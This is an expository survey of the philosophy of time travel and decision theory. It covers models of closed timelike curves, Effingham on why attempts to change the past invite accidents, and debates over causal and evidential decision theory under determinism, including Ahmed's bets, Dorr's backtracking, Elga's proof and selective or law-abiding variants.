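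Noise might also make the tie-break unnecessary. *Information Flow of quantum states interacting with closed timelike curves* (2010) claims that every physical interaction involves some noise, and that any noise leaves only the solution with the greatest entropy. *Ralph's equivalent circuit model, revised Deutsch's maximum entropy rule* (2017) gives counterexamples to this derivation and finds no physical principle behind the tie-break. The kind of noise matters because the single bit's weights depend on the ratio of its two error rates, however small they are. Error rates of 1% and 3% give a 1 the weight 0.25, and so do rates a million times smaller in the same ratio.

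Devices that are almost identical can therefore have very different values. Aaronson and Watrous compare a process that occasionally turns a 1 into a 0, but never the reverse, with one that occasionally turns a 0 into a 1, but never the reverse. However rare the errors are, a 1 has a stable weight of 0 in the first process and 1 in the second. If a 1 pays 100, having the second device rather than the first is worth 100. If the agent keeps only consistent runs and the error rate is one in a million, that advantage is worth about 0.00005.

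### Keeping only the consistent runs

The second rule corresponds to a rival model. Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010), in *Closed timelike curves via post-selection*, point out that Deutsch's condition preserves the overall statistics but not the identity of what travels. In the grandfather paradox, a traveller who enters the curve alive comes out dead, and one who enters dead comes out alive. The mixture of living and dead travellers stays at 50:50 only because each state turns into the other.

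Lloyd and colleagues instead require that measuring a system before it enters a closed timelike curve give the same results as measuring it after it comes out, including any correlations with things outside. Their model uses teleportation, in which a sender transfers a quantum state to a receiver who holds half of an entangled pair. The receiver usually has to correct the state after hearing the result of the sender's measurement. One possible result requires no correction, so in a sense the receiver had the state before the sender transferred it. Lloyd and colleagues treat the curve as if this result always occurred, which is a form of postselection, or keeping only the runs with a chosen result. The prior in the one-bit example is even because the bit that comes out of the curve belongs to an entangled pair and is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

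If the agent always flips the bit, no run is consistent, and the rule assigns a 1 the undefined weight 0/(0 + 0). Lloyd and colleagues add a postulate that such an event does not happen. Since real equipment is never perfect, postselection keeps the rare runs in which the flip fails. The time traveller in this model therefore always fails to kill her grandfather, whereas in Deutsch's model she always succeeds.

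Making the flip more reliable doesn't supply the missing value. If a 0 escapes flipping three times as often as a 1 does, a 1 has weight 0.25 however rare the escapes are, and other ratios give other weights. An agent evaluating whether to flip the bit should therefore describe her option as trying to flip it, since trying is all she can do at will. The weights for trying depend on how she might fail.

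Lloyd and colleagues tested their predictions without any time travel. They stored one bit in a photon's polarisation and another in its path, and used a rotating plate as a "quantum gun" that flipped the polarisation with adjustable accuracy. Two further bits recorded the polarisation before and after the gun fired. In the runs that passed postselection, these records disagreed with probability 0.01 ± 0.04, so the photon almost never "killed" its past self. Fewer runs passed as the gun became more accurate. The experiment shows the statistics that remain when experimenters discard the runs that fail postselection, but it is not evidence that a real loop would exclude those runs.

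The models also differ over the value of news from the future. Suppose that a bit arrives at noon, you toss a fair coin at one o'clock, and you send the result back. Nothing before the toss settles how it will land. In Deutsch's model the arriving bit is independent of everything outside the curve, so it matches the coin only half the time. Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues (2010) observe in *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* that a traveller's memories of the future would no longer be valid in that model. With postselection, only the runs in which the bit matches the coin survive. If a correct bet on the toss pays 100, the message makes the bet worth 100 with postselection, but it is still worth 50 in Deutsch's model.

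Lloyd and colleagues prefer their model because it needs no tie-break and agrees with earlier methods of calculating quantum behaviour near such curves, but they concede that we don't yet know enough to settle the matter. An unsure agent can weight the models by her credences. If m is her credence in Deutsch's model, the ticket in the noisy case is worth 25m + 49.5(1 − m), and she should take the sure 40 only if m is above about 39%.

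### Weight on impossible histories

Deutsch's probabilities are hard to interpret as weights on possible worlds. In the noisy case, the stable distribution implies that the bit changes between noon and one o'clock with probability

0.25 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.015

But the bit that goes in at one o'clock is the bit that came out at noon. If there is only one history, no possible world contains a change in the bit between those times, so 1.5% of the weight falls on impossible histories. If the agent always flips the bit, all of the weight falls on impossible histories.

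Wallman and Bartlett (2010), in *Revisiting consistency conditions for quantum states of systems on closed timelike curves*, make a similar objection. If a mixed state represents what an observer knows about a system, Deutsch's condition can hide a paradox from the observer without resolving it. An agent who is 50% confident that the bit is 1 both before and after the flip has stable credences, but the bit itself still has to be both 0 and 1. *The Metaphysics of D-CTCs* (2015) adds that Deutsch's condition must rest on something like Lewis's classical ban on contradictory histories.

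Deutsch's condition assumes that the mixture is a physical fact. The Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which many universes exist together, could make sense of that, and Deutsch thinks closed timelike curves would make this interpretation testable. The traveller could leave a universe in which her grandfather lived and kill him in another. This would not be contradictory, but she would not have affected her own past, which might be all she cared about.

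An agent who believes in a single history should therefore keep only the consistent runs. She still needs a prior, and consistency alone doesn't require an even one. If she starts with a credence of 0.25 in a 1, her credence in the noisy case is about 0.246, instead of the 0.495 she would get from an even prior.

### Effingham on accidents

On the single-history view, attempts to change the past may be dangerous. Effingham (2020) argues in *Time travel* that a time traveller has the ability to kill his grandfather but never will. He might miss or have a heart attack. The University of Birmingham's *Time Travel*, a summary of the book, suggests he might shoot the wrong person. Since he won't succeed, whatever could make him fail becomes more probable.

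Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Suppose a marksman would ordinarily kill his target with probability 0.95, miss with probability 0.04, and have a fatal heart attack first with probability 0.01. If the target is his grandfather, only the miss and the heart attack are possible. Dividing each by their total of 0.05 makes the miss 80% likely and the heart attack 20% likely. Let killing the target be worth 100 to him, missing 0, and the heart attack −1,000. With the ordinary probabilities, the attempt scores

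0.95 × 100 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 85

Once he rules out success, it scores

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −200

Better aim lowers the score. If his probability of missing is only 0.001, the heart attack becomes about 91% likely and the score falls to about −909.

Miller (2021) explains in *Time Travel*, a review of Effingham's book, that repeated attempts are also more dangerous. If a time traveler plans ten attempts, each with a 5% chance of failing harmlessly, the probability that all ten fail harmlessly is about one in ten trillion. Even a one-in-a-million heart attack before he starts is ten million times more likely. Effingham similarly argues that in a society with many time machines, a single catastrophe that stops everyone from using them, such as a nuclear war, is more likely than a separate fault in each machine.

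Even a small or accidental change to the past, such as moving a grain of sand from where it actually was, would be as contradictory as a murder. Effingham therefore wants someone to police high-energy physics experiments, in case a particle might otherwise travel back in time by a few nanoseconds.

According to Miller, Effingham holds that the chance of killing the grandfather is the same as the chance of a similar killing without time travel, but that our credence in it should be zero. A theory that used these chances as weights would score the attempt at 85 and recommend the bet on the killing that Effingham rejects, so the weights have to take account of the impossibility.

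In Effingham's Plague case, which Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote, you can use this reasoning to harm an enemy. You can trick him into trying to use a time machine, and the trick itself has a value of −20 to you. Only a virus could stop him, and a random event might release it next week. The chance of this event is minuscule, and you can't affect it. His death is worth 1,000 to you, and his successful use of the machine is worth −10,000. By the ordinary chances, tricking him has an expected value of about −10,020. But Effingham thinks your credence in the enemy's success should be effectively zero, so you should be almost certain that the virus will kill him if you trick him. Tricking him then has an expected value of about 1,000 − 20 = 980, and leaving him alone has an expected value of about 0.

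### Whether the attempt causes the accident

A causal theorist can reply that the marksman's attempt is only evidence of a heart attack, just as smoking was only evidence of the gene. Let h be his credence that he will have a fatal heart attack today whatever he does. If his heart is sound, he will miss. Trying and not trying then both score −1,000h, so he loses nothing by trying. Under EDT, trying scores −200 and not trying scores −10.

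This reply works only if there is a harmless way to fail, and in Plague there is none. If you hold fixed that the virus won't appear, tricking the enemy has no possible outcome. In Lewis's formula, A is tricking the enemy and K is the dependency hypothesis that the virus won't appear whatever you do. C(AK) is zero even though K has nearly all your credence, so V(AK) is undefined and tricking the enemy has no score.

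Effingham's rule about impossible worlds gives a score, since it implies that the virus would appear if you tricked the enemy. The drawback is that your trick then makes a difference to a random event whose chance you cannot affect. An evidential theorist can get 980 without this claim, since she only has to condition on the trick.

Jenann Ismael's work on causal loops supports the view that the accidents have their own causes. *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel* (Price 2026) discusses her use of an example from John Earman, in which a rocket fires a probe into its own past unless it has already detected the probe's return. If everything worked, the rocket would fire the probe if and only if it didn't fire it, so something has to go wrong every time. Ismael imagines technicians launching 70 such rockets every minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years. Each of the more than 400 million launches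 would involve a fault.

She then adds a button that disables the paradoxical mechanism. Launches almost always go smoothly when the technicians use it, and something always goes wrong when they don't, though each fault has a causal history independent of the button. If she is right, leaving the mechanism on is a perfect sign of a fault but doesn't cause one, which gives causal and evidential theorists another Newcomb problem. But Effingham's reasoning about repeated attempts suggests that we should instead expect a single event to stop the laboratory from opening, because hundreds of millions of separate faults are so improbable together.

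Paul Horwich argued that the need for such coincidences makes time travel itself improbable. Price once agreed, but now accepts the reply from Ismael and Nicholas Smith that this begs the question, since the coincidences are improbable only if we assume there are no loops. He still thinks it is reasonable, on pragmatic grounds, to find time travel highly implausible. Causal loops would allow faster-than-light signalling, which many physicists want to exclude, and he knows of no strong argument for including loops in our account of the actual world.

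Doubts about time travel also reduce the danger of an attempt, because a machine that doesn't work is another harmless way to fail. Suppose the marksman is 99% confident that his machine is useless. Ruling out success then leaves a total probability of 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9905, and the probability of a heart attack rises only from 1% to about 1.01%. The attempt scores about −10.1, compared with −10 for staying at home. In Plague, you are certain that the machine is in mint condition, which excludes such doubts. Nobody is that certain that a particle accelerator could send a particle back in time, so the case for policing accelerators depends on how likely that is and on how bad the accident would be.

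## Choices in a deterministic world

The past rules out success for a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather. If determinism is true, everyone is always in a similar position, because the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together rule out every option except the one the agent takes. A causal theorist who holds both fixed because the agent can influence neither therefore has only one option left to evaluate.

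Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, states the conflict as an argument about blinking. Suppose determinism is true and you didn't blink just now. It seems that if you had blinked, the distant past and the laws would have been the same. It also seems that anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true. But the distant past and the laws together imply that you didn't blink, so if you had blinked, you would not have blinked.

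Dorr thinks we can't accept this conclusion, since people reason well about what would happen in simple deterministic systems, such as rows of dominoes. He also sees no good reason to give up the step about what follows. That leaves a choice between the past and the laws. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* identifies this choice as the source of CDT's trouble with determinism.

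### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis does not hold the actual laws fixed when considering what would have happened had someone chosen differently. Ahmed illustrates his account with Richard Nixon and a button on a washing machine. If Nixon doesn't press the button, the closest worlds in which he does press it match the actual world exactly until shortly beforehand. Then, perhaps, a neuron fires in his brain that did not actually fire, and everything afterward follows the actual laws. Lewis calls the extra firing a small miracle, meaning a local violation of the actual laws, and denies that Nixon's act would cause it.

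Lewis doubted that a world with our laws could stay close to ours for long and then diverge at the right moment, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. Dorr replies that our best deterministic theories are continuous, so a world that starts in a state close enough to the actual initial state will stay as similar to ours as you like for as long as you like. Because small differences grow, worlds that are almost identical until now can still continue in very different ways. Dorr argues that for any number on a roulette wheel, some world with our laws stays very close to ours until the spin and then has the ball land on that number. He expects neurons to behave similarly. So on his view, if you had blinked, the whole past would have been different, but only in microscopic details.

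This is a backtracking counterfactual by the usual definition, but it changes much less of the past than most backtracking counterfactuals do. A man looking out of a tenth-floor window might say that if he had jumped, it would have been because there was a safety net below. On Dorr's account, the pavement below would still have been bare, so the jump would have killed him.

One worry is that this makes present choices cause past events. Dorr answers that Lewis's account also makes the past depend on present choices, though over a shorter period, since the miracle comes a little before the act and the last few moments before the act would also have been different. If that short stretch of dependence is not backward causation, it is hard to see why a longer one should be.

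Dorr's main argument for keeping the laws fixed uses the example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true, deterministic law L. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern during a debate, L would have been false and Frank's career would have been a mistake. Frank could also console himself after doing something foolish by thinking that if he hadn't done it, his life's work would have been worthless.

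A defender of Lewis might look for an equally awkward case for Dorr's account. Dorr gives the example of Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, imply that there is no glass on her lectern during a certain debate. On Dorr's account, if there had been a glass there, her career would have been a mistake. He finds this much easier to accept, because she staked her career on a claim about that lectern. Deterministic laws are probably simple enough for people to study and care about, but a description of the early universe that determined the position of a glass would be far too complicated for anyone to think about, except indirectly, as Lavinia does.

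### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed built a counterexample to CDT from a roundabout description of this kind. It appears in his draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, and he published a version in 2014 as *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. In the example, Suzie believes in determinism but also believes she is free, at least in the sense that a decision theory should be able to advise her. Billy has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and Suzie must take one of two bets on P.

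| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. So if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, and if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she chooses, so the evidential scores are 1 for Bet 2 and −1 for Bet 1.

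To apply CDT, Ahmed makes P more exact. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand.

1. Whether P is true at a world depends only on that world's state on that day, because the laws that P refers to are always the actual ones.
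2. On Lewis's account, the world would have been in its actual state that day whether she raised her hand or lowered it.
3. So either P would be true whichever bet she took, or P would be false whichever bet she took.
4. Her weight for P, written p, is therefore the same under both options.

The causal scores are

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 for every p, so CDT recommends the bet that Suzie is sure to lose.

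Bet 1 gets its high score from worlds in which P is true and Suzie raises her hand anyway. She knows that none of these is the actual world, because something in each of them breaks the actual laws. Ahmed shows this by relabelling the columns. At every world that a causal theorist considers, Bet 1 loses $1 if the actual laws hold for the next five minutes and wins $10 if they don't, while Bet 2 wins $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they don't. According to CDT, Suzie should therefore bet against the laws of nature, although she is certain that they will hold.

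Ahmed argues that CDT doesn't allow the obvious response, which is to delete the two impossible results from the table, leaving a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2. Suppose Suzie is 50% confident that she will lower her hand, and so 50% confident of P. If the past doesn't depend on her choice, P must keep its 50% weight when she considers raising her hand. The scores are then 4.5 for Bet 1 and −4.5 for Bet 2.

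A causal theorist could instead say that Suzie's choice causes P to have been true or false. This follows from Price's view of causation, which treats a correlation as causal if it persists when a free agent controls one side of it. CDT would then recommend Bet 2. But every determined act would also have to cause all the past events that determined it. Ahmed doubts that such a theory is about causation at all, though he has no further argument against anyone who accepts it.

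Another reply is that determinism would leave Suzie with no real choice. Ahmed answers with a version in which the laws are chancy. Some past fact Q is 20% likely if she takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it isn't, and Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it isn't. Bet 1 is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. This version is less of a problem for CDT than the original because it has the structure of a Newcomb problem with a fallible predictor, and anyone who takes both boxes in that problem already accepts that people who choose the better option can do worse on average.

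### Affirming a law you believe

Ahmed's companion case, from *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), concerns the laws directly. Alice has strong evidence for a deterministic system of laws, L. She must either affirm or deny L, and she cares only about saying something true, which is worth 1 to her, while saying something false is worth 0. If she is 95% confident of L, and her choice is no evidence about it, affirming L has an evidential score of 0.95 and denying it has a score of 0.05.

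CDT gives the opposite advice if it uses Lewis's counterfactuals. Wolfgang Schwarz explains why in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. Suppose L is true and Alice is going to affirm it. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have made L false, so her denial would have been true. Now suppose L is true and she is going to deny it. If she had affirmed it, a miracle would again have made L false, so she would have said something false either way. Let x be her credence that L is true and she will affirm it, and y her credence that L is true and she will deny it. Assume that if L is false, it would have been false whatever she did.

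| Alice's situation | Credence | Value of affirming L | Value of denying L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | x | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she denies it | y | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 1 − x − y | 0 | 1 |

Affirming L scores x, and denying it scores x + (1 − x − y). The difference, 1 − x − y, is the agent's credence that L is false, so denying L scores higher whenever that credence is above zero. If she is 95% confident of L, denying it scores 0.05 more.

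Schwarz imagines a colleague asking Alice whether she accepts L, given all the evidence for it. She would have to say that she believes L, but that L would have been false if she had affirmed it. Dorr adds that knowing what she will do won't change her mind. If she is sure that she will deny L, then x is 0 and y is 0.95. She expects to say something false, but affirming L scores 0 and denying it still scores 0.05.

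Dorr takes this as further evidence that the laws should stay fixed. On his account, L doesn't depend on what Alice says, so CDT gives affirming L a value of 0.95 and denying L a value of 0.05. His account also implies that Suzie should take Bet 2, because if she had raised her hand, the remote past would have been slightly different and P would have been false.

Schwarz points out that holding the laws fixed creates the mirror image of Alice's problem. Suppose you are confident that the laws are deterministic and have strong evidence, perhaps from God, that the state of the early universe, together with L, implies that you will lower your arm. You affirm this claim by lowering your arm and deny it by raising your arm. If the claim is true and you are going to affirm it, then on Dorr's account, had you denied it, it would have been false and your denial true. By the same reasoning as before,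 you should deny a claim about the past that you have excellent reason to believe. Dorr can reply, as he does about Lavinia, that it is no surprise if such an odd claim depends on what you do. This reply makes the result less damaging than Alice's but doesn't remove it.

### Elga's proof

These arguments leave open whether some other causal theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, could give better advice. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a very wide class of theories cannot. He uses two cases in which you must choose whether to raise your hand, and you have the same credences in both. D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and you are more than 50% confident of it. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that you raise your hand.

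In the first case, raising your hand affirms D and not raising it denies D. You care only about saying something true, so a true statement is worth 1 and a false one is worth 0. Elga's first verdict, which he calls Bet, is that you should raise your hand.

In the second case you greatly prefer H to be true, which is worth M to you, and slightly prefer not to raise your hand, which is worth T. You can't influence the state of the world in 1900, and not raising your hand is better by T whether H is true or false. The second verdict is therefore that you should not raise your hand, whatever positive values M and T have. Elga calls this verdict Two-box because the same reasoning supports taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

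The third assumption concerns how a theory scores options. It must average the values of worlds using weights that are never negative, add up to 1 for each option, and fall only on worlds where you take that option. The weights must come from your credences by a single rule that applies in both cases. Elga calls such theories suppositional, and they include EDT, Lewis's theory and the versions of CDT that use counterfactuals. Any such theory assigns weights of this form:

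| Option | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Don't raise it | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. If D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have been one that leads to your raising it, so H is true. If D is true and you don't raise your hand, H is false.

1. In the first case, raising your hand scores a, the weight of the worlds where you affirm D and D is true. Not raising it scores d + f, the weight of the worlds where you deny D and D is false. Bet therefore requires a to be greater than d + f.
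2. In the second case, raising your hand scores M(a + b) and not raising it scores Md + T. Two-box requires the second score to be higher even when T is tiny compared with M, so d must be at least a + b.
3. Since b and f can't be negative, step 2 implies that d + f is at least a. This contradicts step 1.

For example, suppose a theory gives D a weight of 0.9 when you raise your hand. H then has a weight of at least 0.9. Two-box requires H to have at least as much weight when you don't raise your hand, and D is false in every world where H is true and you don't raise it. Denying D therefore scores at least 0.9, and affirming it cannot score more than denying it.

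Elga also shows why a causal theorist cannot treat both H and D as independent of the choice. If they were, each would keep its weight whether or not you raised your hand. When you don't raise it, H and D are never true together, so their weights add up to at most 1. When you raise it, H is true in every world where D is, so H must have at least as much weight as D. D therefore has a weight of at most 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that you are more than 50% confident of it.

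Defenders of small miracles have to give up Bet, while Dorr and evidential theorists give up Two-box. Keeping both verdicts requires a different kind of theory, such as one that holds the laws fixed when the agent bets on the laws and the past fixed when the agent bets on the past. Elga objects that it isn't obvious how such a theory should handle a choice that combines the two, and he doesn't settle on a solution. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, and Fusco (2023), among others, have proposed repairs.

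### Whether choices select between pasts

In his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed draws the more radical conclusion that an agent chooses between worlds with different pasts, rather than between possible futures that share a single past, as people tend to picture it. Suzie chooses between a world in which P was always true and one in which it was always false. The pasts of such worlds usually differ only in microscopic ways that matter to nobody, but Billy's bets give her a reason to care about the difference.

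This picture fits EDT, since every world that has weight under EDT keeps its own past and laws. But the picture does not by itself support EDT, because Dorr can accept it too. On his theory, you should still take both of Newcomb's boxes, since what the opaque box contains is among the ordinary facts about the past that would have been the same if you had chosen differently.

Ahmed objects that a theory like Dorr's no longer deserves the name "causal", because it lets the weight of a past event vary with a choice that doesn't cause it. Dorr doesn't care about the name and thinks the usual judgements about Newcomb's problem are reason enough to accept the theory. Gallow also points out that nearly all of the original causal theories were explicitly about counterfactuals.

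In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz raises a better objection to Dorr. In the bet on the past, lowering your hand would not make P true. Nothing good results from lowering it, and in a version of the case where you enjoy raising your hand, lowering it is unpleasant in itself, so it is hard to see what would make it the right choice.

Schwarz also resists Ahmed's verdict on the bet itself. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried it on, including the causal theorists, preferred Bet 2, but Schwarz suspects that they did so because of how Ahmed tells the story. Billy can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he will presumably pay according to which way Suzie moves her hand. Her winnings then depend on something she controls, so CDT also recommends Bet 2.

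The wording of P causes a further problem. If P says only that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she can arguably make it false by taking Bet 1. Adding "the laws of the actual world" to P doesn't help, and Schwarz shows why with a seemingly unlosable bet that everything is just as it actually is. Suppose that sentence describes this particular world in every detail. If you had bet against it, your bet would have been different, so the sentence would have been false and you would have won. Ahmed's P can likewise mean something that Suzie's choice makes true, or something about the remote past that her choice doesn't affect. Schwarz thinks readers judge the bet by the first meaning, while the argument about CDT depends on the second.

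To avoid the ambiguity, P has to name a particular system of laws, as Elga's H does. Suzie might be wrong about those laws, so if she takes Bet 1, she is now only as sure of losing as she is of the laws. Schwarz thinks this version is just Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world in place of the prediction, and he leans towards the option that CDT recommends. That seems reasonable for anyone who already takes both boxes. A causal theorist can add that if Suzie takes Bet 1 and loses $1, Bet 2 would have lost her $10.

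The case of Alice is harder to explain away, and Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that she should affirm L. Some causal theorists respond that her situation is not a genuine decision, so CDT need not give any advice. Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what she should do. James Joyce responds similarly but, on Schwarz's reading, ends up defending the denial of L. Ahmed replies to those who would exempt determined choices that decision theory is meant for the decisions people actually face, whether or not the past determines them. Otherwise, evidence for determinism would be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us. Alice's choice is also ordinary, since she only has to say whether she believes a scientific theory.

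Schwarz's 2014 post ends with a harder case for EDT, which combines the past and the laws. You have strong evidence both for L and for the claim that the early universe, together with L, implies that you will lower your arm. You affirm the conjunction of the two by lowering your arm and deny it by raising your arm. If you raise your arm, the conjunction must be false, so denying it has an evidential score of 1. Affirming it scores less than 1 if you have any doubt about it. EDT therefore tells you to deny something you have strong evidence for, just as CDT told Alice to. An evidential theorist can reply that anyone who follows this advice will say something true, whereas Alice expects to say something false. But if you are confident of the conjunction, you must also be confident that you will lower your arm, so EDT recommends an option you are almost certain you won't take.

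## Proposed weightings for a deterministic world

Lewis's formula also has a technical fault. In Suzie's bet on the past, it gives neither of her bets a score. Let P be the claim that the distant past and the actual laws determine that she lowers her hand. She is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. Suppose that P and its negation are the only dependency hypotheses that matter, and let p be her credence in P.

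| Option | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | credence 0, value undefined | credence 1 − p, value −1 |
| Bet 2 | credence p, value 1 | credence 0, value undefined |

To score Bet 1, the formula needs a value for taking Bet 1 when P is true. She has no credence in that combination, so the value is undefined, as it was in Effingham's Plague case:

U(Bet 1) = p × (undefined) + (1 − p) × (−1)

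Bet 2 has the same kind of gap where P is false. Ahmed filled both gaps with counterfactuals. On Lewis's account, if P is true, then if Suzie had taken Bet 1, a small miracle would have occurred and she would have won $10.

Someone who believes in determinism rarely runs into such gaps. A hypothesis like "the bulb is dead" leaves open what she will do, even if she is sure that something in the past determines it. The gaps appear when the hypotheses imply which option she takes. Here they must imply this, because her winnings depend on P.

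### Leaving out what the laws forbid

If we ignore the missing terms, we have to scale up the remaining weights so that each bet's weights add up to 1. Without scaling, Bet 1 would score −(1 − p) and Bet 2 would score p, so Bet 2 would win. But if someone promised Suzie an extra $100 whatever happens, Bet 1 would score 99(1 − p) and Bet 2 would score 101p. She would then have to switch to Bet 1 if p were below 49.5%, even though a guaranteed $100 is no reason to change bets.

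Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose a rule that does this, which they call selective causal decision theory.

1. For each option A, find every dependency hypothesis on which taking A would break a law. Let X be the claim that one of these hypotheses is true.
2. Replace the credence C(K) in each hypothesis with C(K | not X).
3. Score A with these new credences as the weights.

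For Bet 1 the rule drops P, so all the weight goes to the negation of P, and the score is −1. For Bet 2 it drops the negation of P, and the score is 1, so Suzie should take Bet 2.

Sandgren and Williamson drop these outcomes because it would be futile to aim at them. In their example, Simone is 99% confident of a claim H about the past. If she accepts a bet on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it isn't. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't accept. Counting every outcome, accepting scores 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. The selective rule drops the outcome in which she accepts and H is true, so accepting scores −$10, while refusing scores $0. Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is evidential reasoning, because they drop an outcome only if the laws forbid it and keep it otherwise, even if the option makes it very unlikely.

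In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain of determinism knows that the laws rule out either one-boxing or two-boxing, but she doesn't know which. She can't identify any outcome as ruled out, so every outcome keeps its weight, and taking both boxes is still $1,000 better than taking one.

James Joyce would avoid the problem by denying that Suzie has a decision to make, since each hypothesis in her table leaves her only one option. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case that has three options and three hypotheses, where each hypothesis rules out one option and leaves two.

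| Option | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 (forbidden) | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 (forbidden) | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 (forbidden) |

Whichever hypothesis is true, the agent has two options left, so this is a decision even by Joyce's standard. If she is equally confident of all three hypotheses and counts every outcome, A1 scores about 33 and the others about 7 each. But she can never gain anything by choosing A1. Under the selective rule, A1 scores 0 and the others score 10 each.

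In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment objects to a different part of Joyce's view, that someone unsure about determinism should evaluate her options on the assumption that it is false, since only then does she have a choice. Suppose one bet pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise, while another loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. On Joyce's view, she should take the second bet even if she is 99% confident that determinism is true.

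One problem with the selective rule is deciding how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break a law. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that P determines that she takes Bet 2, and equally confident that its negation determines that she takes Bet 1. If the rule requires certainty, it drops nothing, and Bet 1 is $9 better again. If it requires only 95% confidence, she should take Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge, but don't choose among the three. A rule that requires certainty would rarely help anyone, because hardly anyone is certain that physics is deterministic.

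A case from Kment causes trouble even when the agent is certain. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads, and Suzie doesn't know how it landed. Raising her hand is now a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. Either bet pays $1. If she raises her hand, P is false, so she has a 40% chance of winning, with heads. If she lowers it, P is true, so she has a 60% chance of winning, with tails, and she should therefore lower it. But she could lawfully win or lose either bet, so Kment argues that the selective rule drops nothing. Raising then scores 0.6p + 0.4 and lowering scores only 0.6p.

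A defender might reply that the rule applies to hypotheses, not to outcomes. If P is true and the coin landed tails, both bets would win, and the laws forbid raising her hand. If P is false and the coin landed tails, both would lose, and the laws forbid lowering it. If we drop these two hypotheses and take p to be 50%, raising scores 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and lowering scores 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so raising still wrongly scores higher. To get 0.4 and 0.6, the rule would have to divide the heads hypothesis according to whether P is true. Sandgren and Williamson's definition doesn't allow this, because a dependency hypothesis records only what each option would lead to, and if the coin landed heads, that is the same whether or not P is true.

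### Fixing the laws, the past or both

The selective rule does not help Alice, who must affirm or deny the deterministic laws L. She has no idea which answer L determines she will give, so the rule drops nothing. With Lewis's small miracles, she should still deny L even though she believes it.

A causal theory that accepts backtracking, such as Dorr's, gives good advice to both Alice and Suzie and still recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes. It goes wrong when someone bets directly on the past, as Schwarz's mirror image of Alice's case showed. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* describes an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in state c.

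| Option | The universe began in c | It began in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

If she takes bet a, she gets $10, but if she had taken bet b, the initial state would have been different and she would have got $11. If she takes bet b, she gets $1, and bet a would have paid nothing. Bet b is $1 better whichever she takes, so the backtracking theory recommends it, even though she is certain that the universe began in c. Allowing small miracles leads to the same mistake when the bet is on whether a miracle will occur.

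In a version closer to Suzie's, Kment replaces P with the claim that the laws, whatever they are, and the universe's actual state yesterday together determine that she lowers her hand. A theory that keeps the laws fixed then gives this claim the same weight under both options, so Bet 1 is again $9 better.

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* keeps both the past and the laws fixed by using impossible worlds, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Suppose L and the past determine that Alice affirms L. The closest world where she denies it has the same past and obeys L, so it contains a contradiction. Since L is still true there, her denial is false. Affirming L therefore scores 0.95 and denying it scores 0.05, as they should.

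A theory that allows one contradiction still has to keep others out. In a world where Alice both affirms and denies L, for example, she would say something true even though she denied it. The proposal handles this by counting worlds with fewer impossible events as closer. Schwarz had worried about how to value a contradictory outcome. The proposal values the world by what the agent gets in it. This works for Alice because she either wins or loses, but it would be harder to apply if the contradiction affected something she cared about.

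Impossible worlds also offer a way around Elga's proof. In his table, worlds where D is true, H is false and you raise your hand have no weight, because they are impossible. If impossible worlds can have weight, H and D can each keep the same weight whether or not you raise your hand. Affirming D then scores higher in his first case, and not raising your hand scores higher in the second.

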